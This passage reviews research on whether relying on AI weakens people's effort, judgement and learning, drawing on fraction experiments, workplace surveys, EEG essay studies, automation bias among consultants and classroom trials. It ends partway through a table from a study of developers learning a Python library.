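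Records of AI use show skilled people getting a lot done, while experiments often find weaker unassisted performance. Fan argues that these findings do not conflict, because the records mostly capture people using skills they already have (the "stock"), and the experiments mostly test people who are still building them ("formation"). An AI company can see that a student got an essay, but not whether she could now write one herself. Experiments can test that, but Fan's examples have at most about a thousand participants. Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap" and concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding learning across a whole population.

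Fan proposes a "bridge study" in which students would agree to share their AI conversations from ordinary coursework. Researchers would classify each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting, and compare these records with the same students' results on tests taken without AI. The tests would include unfamiliar problems, and students would take them before the period of AI use, immediately after it and again later. Fan expects effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of students.

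The students would still choose how to use AI, so Fan also wants an experiment that assigns some of them an AI that gives answers and others one that gives hints or comments on or grades their attempts. Consent is a practical difficulty because students who know that researchers will read their conversations may use AI differently, although Fan would keep the data from the instructors who grade them.

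Trattner's protocol is for AI tools that help people judge whether a claim is true, but the same design could work for other skills. One group gets the AI's verdict first, and a second sees evidence and must make a judgement before seeing the verdict. A third practises without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated. One to two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

Trattner calls the difference between two groups on that later test the "Epistemic Transfer Effect". A second measure, the "Tool-Removal Cost", is how much better people do with the AI than without it right after practice, when they are randomly assigned to have it or not. Despite its name, this measure shows only how much the tool helps at that moment, not whether anyone has lost a skill.

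In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with AI later score 70 percent, people who practised without it also score 70, and people who did not practise score 60. The AI group learned something, and as much as it would have learned without AI. A study needs both comparison groups to show this. Trattner also warns that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Researchers who want to say that AI did no harm should decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible, then check that the whole plausible range for the gap falls within that limit.

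Trattner's own study with collaborators shows how hard this is. The study had 552 US adults practise checking health claims, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. In the first session, participants using AI had it for four test claims but not for the next four. Their accuracy fell by 19 to 28 points, but because they all lost the AI at the same stage, tiredness or practice could have affected the drop. The later comparison between the two versions of the AI was inconclusive. The study also had no group that skipped practice, so it could not establish whether anyone had gained or lost skill.

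## Does help from AI weaken effort and judgement?

People who have just lost access to an AI may do worse than people who never had one, either because they are less able to solve a problem or because they are less willing to try. Liu and colleagues measured both ability and willingness in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults, published in April 2026. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on right answers, so a skipped problem suggests that someone chose not to try.

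### Losing the AI partway through

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems. About half, picked at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. On those three, the AI group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

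The true effect is probably smaller than that 17-point gap. Liu and colleagues wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying answers. The rules removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users, so many more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. By rough arithmetic, including the dropped people would shrink the gap to about 7 points if they had solved a third of the final problems, and would eliminate it if they had solved none.

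The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding people based on their results. The exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 percent of the AI group and 12.9 percent of the controls. The AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the controls 77 percent. The AI group skipped 10 percent and the controls 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The better estimate of the harm for fractions is therefore about 6 percentage points, and it is unclear whether using AI made people give up more often.

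The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each question presented two short texts and asked, for instance, how the author of one would respond to the other. The 168 eligible participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76 percent right and the control group 89 percent. The AI group skipped 8 percent and the control group 1 percent, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Both differences were statistically significant, but the AI group's 8 percent is only about twenty skipped questions across 85 people, so a few participants clicking through to the end could account for most of them.

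Because skipped problems counted as wrong, the extra skipping explains part of each gap in scores, but only about half even if people would have solved everything they skipped. The rest comes from problems they tried and got wrong, probably because they had missed practice. The control group worked out the earlier problems themselves and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while people who copied answers benefited little from either. This is more a failure to gain from practice than a loss of skill, and neither is likely to be large over a quarter of an hour.

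Liu and colleagues suggest that AI also changes what feels like a normal amount of work. Once people are used to finishing a problem in seconds, solving one by hand seems slower and more tiresome than it did before, which makes them more inclined to use AI for the next one. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. They also measured effort when nothing was at stake. An employee who skips part of a report, or a student who skips an exam question, pays for it, and might persist where these participants did not. The effect may also have been brief, since the test came straight after the AI disappeared. (Trials in schools and universities have followed learners for longer.)

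### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the AI. Most said they had mainly asked it for answers, and these people did worst once they no longer had access to it.

| Second experiment | People | Solved without AI | Skipped | Change in share solved since first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |
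| Asked AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Asked AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |

Because participants chose how to use the AI, the table is not firm evidence that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. Liu and colleagues point out that all these groups had done about equally well on the first test, which suggests that they started with similar skill. But the people who ignored the AI, shown in the last row, scored 12 points higher than the controls, even though both groups solved fractions on their own. Those who ignored it were probably more diligent, or better at the harder problems, in ways that the first test's three easy questions did not reveal. The people who asked for answers may have differed in the opposite direction.

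The 11-point fall among people who asked for answers also does not show that they lost skill, because the first test had only one-step sums, while most of the final problems took two steps or more. The random assignment does establish the overall gap of 6 points, and delegation probably caused most of it, since most of the AI group delegated. The people who asked for hints did no better than the controls, so the AI seems to have neither harmed nor helped their later performance.

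### Thinking less at work

Office workers also decide for themselves how much to think about what an AI gives them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey of 319 knowledge workers that Riva and colleagues review. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe real tasks they had done with it, and collected 936 examples. They treated critical thinking as a set of activities ranging from recalling facts to evaluating quality, and asked whether each took more or less effort with AI than without it.

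The workers said they had thought critically in 59 percent of the examples. They reported less effort in most examples, from 79 percent for understanding and organising ideas to 55 percent for evaluating them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI for the particular task, on a five-point scale, went with half the odds of reporting any critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with odds about 30 percent higher. Their general trust in AI was unrelated to whether they reported thinking critically, so they seem to have decided case by case.

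Some of those decisions look sensible. One worker asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and did not think further about it, knowing it could do that. Other reasons were more worrying. A sales representative had no time to ponder the results because they had a daily quota to meet and could be fired for missing it. Fifty-eight people mentioned trouble inspecting the AI's response, often because they did not know the subject well enough to tell whether it was right. Only 13 of the 319 mentioned building their own skills as a reason to think critically, while 116 mentioned wanting to avoid bad consequences.

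The workers also described putting their effort into different parts of their work. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws noticed that it tended to invent material that agreed with his argument, so he spent valuable time checking its answers. Lee and colleagues describe this as a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out a task to overseeing it. This overseeing role is close to the job Bainbridge's plant operators had, and it depends on knowledge that people gained by doing the work.

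These are people's own accounts of their thinking. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort with less critical thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's answer. The participants were also younger and more comfortable with technology than most workers. And people can think little about a task they hand over without losing the ability to do it, just as a passenger who ignores the road can still drive.

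Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, mentioned earlier, looked more directly at the link between AI use and thinking ability. According to *PAUSE* (2026), which reviews this research, Gerlich found that cognitive offloading mediated the link between heavier AI use and weaker critical thinking, and that the link was strongest in younger users. "Mediated" here means that, statistically, the link largely runs through how much people offload. This interpretation assumes that AI use comes first, which a single survey cannot establish, so Gerlich's result is mainly a reason to run experiments on younger users.

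### Brain recordings of essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed study in this area, divided 54 people into three groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group kept to its method for three sessions. The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to estimate how strongly different brain regions were working together as people wrote. This connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written, and felt the least ownership of them.

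These results show little more than that people write less of an essay themselves when AI writes it for them. The fourth session was meant to test whether any effects lasted. Eighteen people returned and switched conditions, with former ChatGPT users writing unaided and people who had written unaided using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had lower brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement. They concluded that heavy reliance on AI may build up "cognitive debt", a phrase that soon spread beyond the study.

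Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the dataset but dispute many of the conclusions Kosmyna and colleagues drew from it. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. Some comparisons between essay topics involved only two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to a thousand statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they chose them or corrected for their number. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Their paper also contradicts itself, reporting in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who switched to ChatGPT, and the reverse in another.

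Other objections concern what the measurements mean. A connection counted as "significant" in this study if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of significant connections does not show how active a participant's brain was overall. Lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or weaker motivation as easily as weaker thinking. The search-engine group's results also weaken the case for cognitive debt, because its members relied on an outside tool but could quote their essays as well as people with no tool. In the fourth session, participants wrote on prompts they had seen before, and no group kept its old tool for comparison, so familiarity with the prompt may explain some of the differences.

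The last objection is the most damaging, because the fourth session is the only part of the study that addresses lasting effects. The finding about quotation is easier to believe and agrees with earlier research in which people remembered less of what they had offloaded. A separate experiment, *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), asked students to rate their own mental effort after writing an essay with or without ChatGPT, and also reports lower engagement among those who used it. Neither study shows that people thought less well afterwards.

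### Following the AI when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own knowledge or the available evidence contradicts it. Suppose the retail analyst's AI drafts a report that blames bad weather for a fall in sales, but she has a table showing that sales began to fall a week before the weather turned. If she sends the report anyway, she has made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. If the AI overlooks a fault in the figures and she misses it because nothing prompted her to look, she has made an error of omission. In both cases she may be able to analyse sales but not have used that ability, so testing her without AI would not reveal the problem.

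The best evidence of this with generative AI comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it in 2023 and published it in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

In one assignment, consultants had to come up with a new product and plan its launch, which GPT-4 was good at. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32 percent higher. Consultants in the lower half on an initial assessment improved by 31 percent and those in the upper half by 11 percent.

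The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent with GPT-4 and 60 percent with GPT-4 and the overview. Consultants with GPT-4 alone were therefore nearly twice as likely to get it wrong as those without AI. Because chance decided who got the AI, it very likely caused the extra mistakes. Perhaps the overview made people more confident in the tool, which would fit what Lee and colleagues found about confidence and critical thinking, but that is a guess.

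Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. GPT-4's answer did not indicate to the consultants which side they were on. Because the researchers picked both tasks, the experiment does not show how often similar-seeming consulting tasks fall on opposite sides. It also did not test whether anyone's skill had changed afterwards.

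GPT-4 was also an early model, since replaced by far stronger ones. A current model would probably catch the point in the interview notes, and consultants would then be right to follow it. Relying on AI can be a good policy even when it is sometimes wrong. If an AI got cases like this one right 95 percent of the time, a consultant who always copied it would do better than one who worked alone and was right 84.5 percent of the time. Checking the AI's answers improves on that only if the consultant can tell the good ones from the bad ones. Otherwise it wastes time or introduces new mistakes. But a consultant who has seen the AI give the right answer nineteen times has little reason to read the interview notes the twentieth time, just as the accountants in the Northern European firm stopped examining reports that were always correct.

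People may also defer to an AI in the steps leading up to a decision. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters, who mostly felt they had the final say on whom to hire. But many used AI to write the job's requirements, draft the scoring guide for interviews and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't consider anything it left out. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" for this reason, and they also describe recruiters, especially junior ones, losing expertise.

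The evidence here is thin. The researchers found most of their interviewees by messaging 560 people, observed no hiring decisions, and did not measure whether the AI's summaries were worse than a tired recruiter's own notes. Still, the consultants made mistakes even though they had the interview notes. Someone who sees only the AI's summary of an interview is even less likely to notice a mistake.

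### Illusion of competence

An illusion of competence is a mistaken belief that one has mastered something, usually because the work felt easy or turned out well. AI could produce this illusion by supplying correct answers. In the first fraction experiment, someone who copied twelve answers saw the same twelve correct results as someone who had worked them out. With no failures to learn from, the copier got no information about what they could do alone.

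Liu and colleagues argue that struggling with problems teaches people about their own abilities as well as the subject, and that people who never work independently do not find out what they are capable of. Their experiments could not confirm this. Confirming it would have required asking participants, before the last three problems, how many they expected to solve, and then comparing those predictions with their scores.

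Memory research outside AI firmly supports the idea. In the keystroke experiments, for example, easier practice left people overconfident. The evidence from AI is more mixed. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the only students who badly overestimated what AI would do for their scores were those who had not used it. That result is about AI's average benefit, though, and a student could judge that benefit accurately and still be wrong about her own understanding.

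There is also some evidence of the opposite error. In Zhu and colleagues' surveys, people who let AI do more of their thinking rated their independent ability lower. The ChatGPT users in the EEG study felt less ownership of their essays, which seems accurate given ChatGPT's part in writing them. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey doubted that they could check grammar or write a legal letter themselves, and accepted the AI's output by default.

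Both errors can lead people to practise less. Someone who thinks she already understands statistics sees no need to work through the exercises, and someone who thinks she could never understand it lets the AI do them. But the remedies differ. An unassisted test would correct the first person's overconfidence, and might also help the second if she did better than she feared.

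## Do students learn less when they use AI?

The fraction experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants had little at stake. Other researchers have run randomised trials with school and university students, some lasting a term or longer. On later tests without AI, students who had used it did worse than the control group in Turkey and Brazil, but better in Vermont and Sierra Leone. The average effect in pooled trials is positive but modest, and the most convincing evidence of harm concerns a plain chatbot that would give students the answer.

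### Harm in Turkey and Brazil

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised mathematics with GPT-4 as a plain chatbot, a second used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solution, and a control group practised without AI. All three groups then took a test unaided.

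KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that during practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more problems correctly than the control group, and students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 percent more. On the test, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent below the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

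The loss looks smaller in standard deviations, the unit other trials use. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the tutor group outscored the plain-chatbot group by 0.18 SD. Since the tutor group matched the control group, the plain chatbot probably reduced students' learning by about that much. The students were still learning the topic, so this was a failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of one. The tutor's result is also a little disappointing, because its users got more than twice as many practice problems right as students working alone but learned no more.

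*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a much larger loss. The trial gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to research a topic in AI and prepare a ten-minute presentation. A randomly chosen half used ChatGPT however they liked, and the other half used course notes, library databases and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, they took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the others 68.5 percent, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations.

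The evidence for that figure is weaker. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided ChatGPT, though if some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger. The test covered all the topics evenly, but each student had prepared only one, so most questions were about material the student had at best heard a classmate present. Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but there was no test at the start of the 45 days, so those students may have learned less to begin with.

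### Benefit when study time was fixed

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in the trial described earlier, in which 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont all had the same 35 minutes to study. On unaided tests, the group with access to AI led by 0.28 SD straight afterwards and by 0.21 SD a week later. Their unaided essays a week later were also better, by 0.24 SD, and the clearest improvement was in their use of evidence and examples. (The essay result is about as uncertain as the later test result, with a p-value of 0.083.)

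A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the users by what they had asked for. Of the users, 61 percent had used it only to support their own work, 9 percent only to do the work for them, and 27 percent for both. On a test a week later, those who had used it only for support scored 0.24 SD above the control group, and those who had only delegated scored 0.24 SD below it. But only about six students were in the second group, so its result could easily be due to chance. In the conversations, 29 percent of the students with access had asked for a draft, but only 17 percent said so in a survey. Studies that rely on students' own accounts probably understate delegation.

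These were favourable conditions for learning with AI. The students were academically strong, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600. They worked with proctors watching and their phones put away, and they earned tickets in a $100 lottery for correct test answers and good essays.

### AI tutors in real courses

Google and the organisation Fab AI tested Google's Gemini chatbot in ordinary mathematics lessons with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in the control classrooms received the same training but taught as usual.

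The Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher on a mathematics test that an outside firm designed and ran. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion implies that a typical pupil there gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, which is why the gain looks so large when expressed in years. Google was testing its own product. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, also lists 1,637 pupils tested at the end and only 1,423 in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

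Only 5 percent of pupils' conversations with Gemini focused on getting direct answers, and only 2.1 percent of Gemini's messages provided a direct solution. Stronger pupils gained more, by about 0.2 SD for each SD of initial ability. On that estimate, a pupil one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a free learning website, during daily remedial sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available beside each exercise and would not give away answers, but most pupils hardly used it. Scores on the district's tests rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. For pupils who took part for the whole of the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 SD.

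Even that gain may not have come from the AI, since earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. When Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, the number of messages did not noticeably change.

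In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the site's founder, prefers to rely on the 0.14 figure. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the trial. His choice is reasonable for judging the whole program, since the lower figures include pupils who had already caught up and left the remedial sessions. But the figure does not help to judge Khanmigo, because many control pupils were also using practice software and the trial had no group with Khan Academy alone. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, meaning as a tutor. LA School Report describes a similar problem in a Stanford study. Pupils were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions with an AI tutor, but they used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

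AI can teach well when students work with it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They built practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and compared how much the two groups' exam results had changed from earlier years.

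On exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, students in the classes that started straight away scored 0.32 SD higher, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The AI tools had no detectable effect on how engaged or satisfied students were. Two of the paper's co-authors, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish trial. The paper describes its result as contradicting earlier findings of harm. The conflict is smaller than that suggests, because only the plain chatbot did harm in Turkey, and most instructors in the new trial had students attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

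The result could be inflated. The instructors who built the tools presumably also wrote the exams, and a tool that drills students for their own professor's exam may raise their scores on it more than on an exam written by someone else. The classes with AI also got technical support and an instructor who had just put extra thought into the course. No class in the trial received a ready-made tool, so the trial cannot test Li and colleagues' view that the gains came from letting instructors design the tools.

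| Trial | Students | AI used | Result compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 in a Turkish high school | Plain chatbot | 17% lower on unaided test |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Tutor giving hints | About the same |
| Barcaui | 120 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT, used freely | 0.68 SD lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | Any AI for 35 minutes | 0.21 SD higher after a week |
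| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini in teacher-led lessons | 0.26 SD higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial pupils in 18 Tennessee schools | Khan Academy with AI tutor | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | Tools designed by instructors | 0.32 SD higher on exams |

### Averages across many studies

One of the most cited meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning, by Wang and Fan (2025), averaged the results of many studies and reported substantial gains. Six days after it appeared, another team reanalysed the same data and found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. The journal's editors retracted the paper in April 2026. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *LLAMA LIMA* and cite an audit by O'Neill (2026), who found serious faults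 in all 14 of the peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education that he examined.

One fault is combining scores students earned with AI and scores they earned without it. Li and colleagues point out that some studies test students while they still have the AI. In the Turkish trial, the practice scores would suggest a large benefit from the plain chatbot, even though it lowered exam scores. An average that includes scores earned with AI is a poor measure of learning, however many studies it covers.

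Strohmaier and colleagues maintain a more careful meta-analysis, limited to mathematics, and update it every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average gain of 0.52 SD, with no evidence of publication bias. The average gain is 0.35 SD in the 12 studies that randomly assigned individual students. Only three studies had a delayed test, and the listed inclusion criteria don't require studies to test students without AI.

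The gain in their data was also larger when students had AI as well as a teacher, averaging 0.68 SD, compared with 0.09 SD in the four studies where AI replaced the teacher. That fits the result from Sierra Leone, where teachers planned and led the lessons. But the studies differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot prove that the teacher made the difference.

The most useful average for unassisted skill comes from Contractor and Reyes, who pooled 14 other randomised trials that gave students AI while they learned and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. For comparison, the median effect in a large collection of education trials is 0.10 SD, and structured tutoring by people yields about 0.29 SD. On this evidence, students who learn with AI in a trial usually do a little better. But many of the trials tested tools that researchers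 had designed for teaching, and students doing homework are more likely to use an ordinary chatbot.

### Why the results differ

Students who use AI may learn less partly because they spend less time studying. Barcaui's ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on their presentations, compared with 5.8 hours for the control group. Adjusting for those hours shrinks the gap in test scores from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, so shorter study might explain about two-fifths of it. This estimate is rough because students reported their own hours, and those who worked least may have cared least about the subject. When Contractor and Reyes gave all students the same amount of time, those with AI learned more.

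Spending less time cannot be the whole explanation. The Turkish students practiced in sessions at school, and those with the plain chatbot still learned less. Saving time also doesn't always reduce learning. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a university teacher describes a semester-long experiment in which students with AI spent less time on the course outside class and earned similar grades. If their grades reflect what they knew, they learned more per hour.

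Delegation explains more of the pattern. Contractor and Reyes's students did better a week later if they had kept doing the work themselves, but this evidence is limited because the students chose how to use the AI. Stronger evidence comes from six trials that Contractor and Reyes collected, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners away from simply getting answers, for example with written advice or a tutor that withheld solutions. In four of the six, those learners scored higher on later tests. In one of these four, Gallegos (2026) gave university students guidance on using a course assistant to learn for their final exam, which raised their exam scores by 0.21 SD. In one of the other two, students given written guidance pasted questions into the AI less often but did not score higher on the exam, so delegating less does not always lead to learning more.

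Guided tools are not always better than open ones. The tutor in Turkey avoided the harm of the plain chatbot, but Contractor and Reyes's students gained from ordinary ChatGPT. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) describes a trial in which 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid for good results. Some had only a textbook, and others also had an AI tutor with either restricted or unrestricted access. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that unrestricted access worked better. Students who had to wait for the tutor sent it a burst of questions as soon as they could, which seems to have disrupted their studying. Students with unrestricted access asked shorter questions as they went along. The benefits went mainly to students who knew less at the start and those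 less prone to procrastination and distraction.

That last finding may help explain why the trials differ on who benefits most. In Sierra Leone the stronger pupils gained more, but in the 334-student trial the weaker ones did. Perhaps prior knowledge matters less than whether students can keep themselves working, though neither trial was designed to separate the two.

Students' age does not explain the differences in results well. With AI, undergraduates learned less in Brazil and more in Vermont, while teenagers learned less with one chatbot in Turkey and more with another in Sierra Leone. In Strohmaier and colleagues' data, the gains are largest in primary schools, at 0.83 SD, compared with 0.33 to 0.40 SD for older groups, the opposite of what one would expect if AI mostly harmed the young. But small children seldom use a chatbot alone, and the meta-analysis finds larger gains in group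 and teacher-led settings than for individual work, so the primary-school result is weak evidence of how a ten-year-old would use ChatGPT at home.

The stakes of the later test may matter too. Contractor and Reyes paid for correct answers, the 334 students were working towards a paid exam, and Li and colleagues' students faced real exams. AI helped in all three trials. Barcaui's students gave ungraded presentations and did not know that a test was coming, and the adults in the fraction experiments faced no consequences for wrong answers. None of these trials varied the stakes to test their effect.

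Still, there is good reason to expect stakes to matter, depending on what is rewarded. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even students who cared only about their grades had to learn something to get good ones. A chatbot can now write their essays, but they still need to know the material to do well on a supervised exam. A student who expects such an exam therefore has more reason to ask the AI for an explanation than for a finished essay.

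## Do newcomers to a job still learn it when AI helps?

Employers pay new staff for finished work, and new staff learn most of the job through the work itself, which economists call learning by doing. If AI does the work, new staff can lose that practice even though no one decided to stop training them. In the most widely discussed trial, developers learned less when they had AI. In the longest trial, the result depended on how many years people had worked in the profession. In a law-school trial, having used AI helped beginners do better.

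### Learning a new library against the clock

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once, such as keeping a clock running while it waits for a file. The developers wrote Python every week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant beside their code, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if they asked. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to build two small features: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a routine that fetched records and handled missing ones. Then they took a quiz on Trio without AI.

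The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the developers who coded by hand averaged 67 percent. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 1 percent of the time. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. This is the 52-person trial mentioned earlier, which was too small to measure the gap precisely, but a 20-person pilot found a gap in the same direction. Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, ran the study. Tamkin works there, and Shen was in its research fellowship. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had little to gain from either result.

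The two groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. The median developer with AI hit one error while working, and the median developer without it hit three. The developers without AI also hit far more errors that came from misunderstanding the Trio concepts covered by the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned by resolving those errors on their own. If so, the errors were what memory researchers call a desirable difficulty, but nobody varied the number of errors to check.

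The AI group finished in 23 minutes on average and the other group in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the developer Goedecke complains that people took the study as proof that AI makes users slower and dumber. The finding about speed is much weaker than the one about learning. Four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time, so their group's average understates how long they needed. In the pilot, the AI users were clearly faster, partly because the others lost time on ordinary Python syntax, and the researchers added syntax hints before the main experiment. The hints made it a cleaner test of learning Trio but removed some of the work on which AI saves the most time. About half of the AI users also retyped some or all of the AI's code instead of pasting it. Goedecke calculates that without them, the AI group was 25 percent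 faster. Retyping the code did not improve their quiz scores.

Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn as much overall by doing more tasks. A developer who learns three-quarters as much per task, roughly the ratio of the two quiz scores, would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. But the AI group as a whole saved two minutes in 25, enough for about 9 percent more tasks. Even the 25 percent saving would at best be just enough. The argument also assumes that developers keep learning at the same rate from tasks they hand over to AI, which would take a longer study to test. Goedecke's point about incentives is stronger. Employers pay engineers to deliver working software, so engineers may need to set aside time to study it, much as doctors take courses.

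The experiment's incentives may explain much of the result. The developers were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, where students gained nothing by finishing early and were rewarded for correct answers, those with AI learned more. The subject matter also differed, so incentives are only a likely explanation. Developers in the AI group seem to have noticed that they learned less. They rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

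Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio rather than to programming. The developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which write and run whole programs with little human input. That seems likely for a developer who only reads the result, but the study tested a chat assistant, not an agent.

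### Six ways of using the assistant

To see how the AI users had worked, Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
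| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
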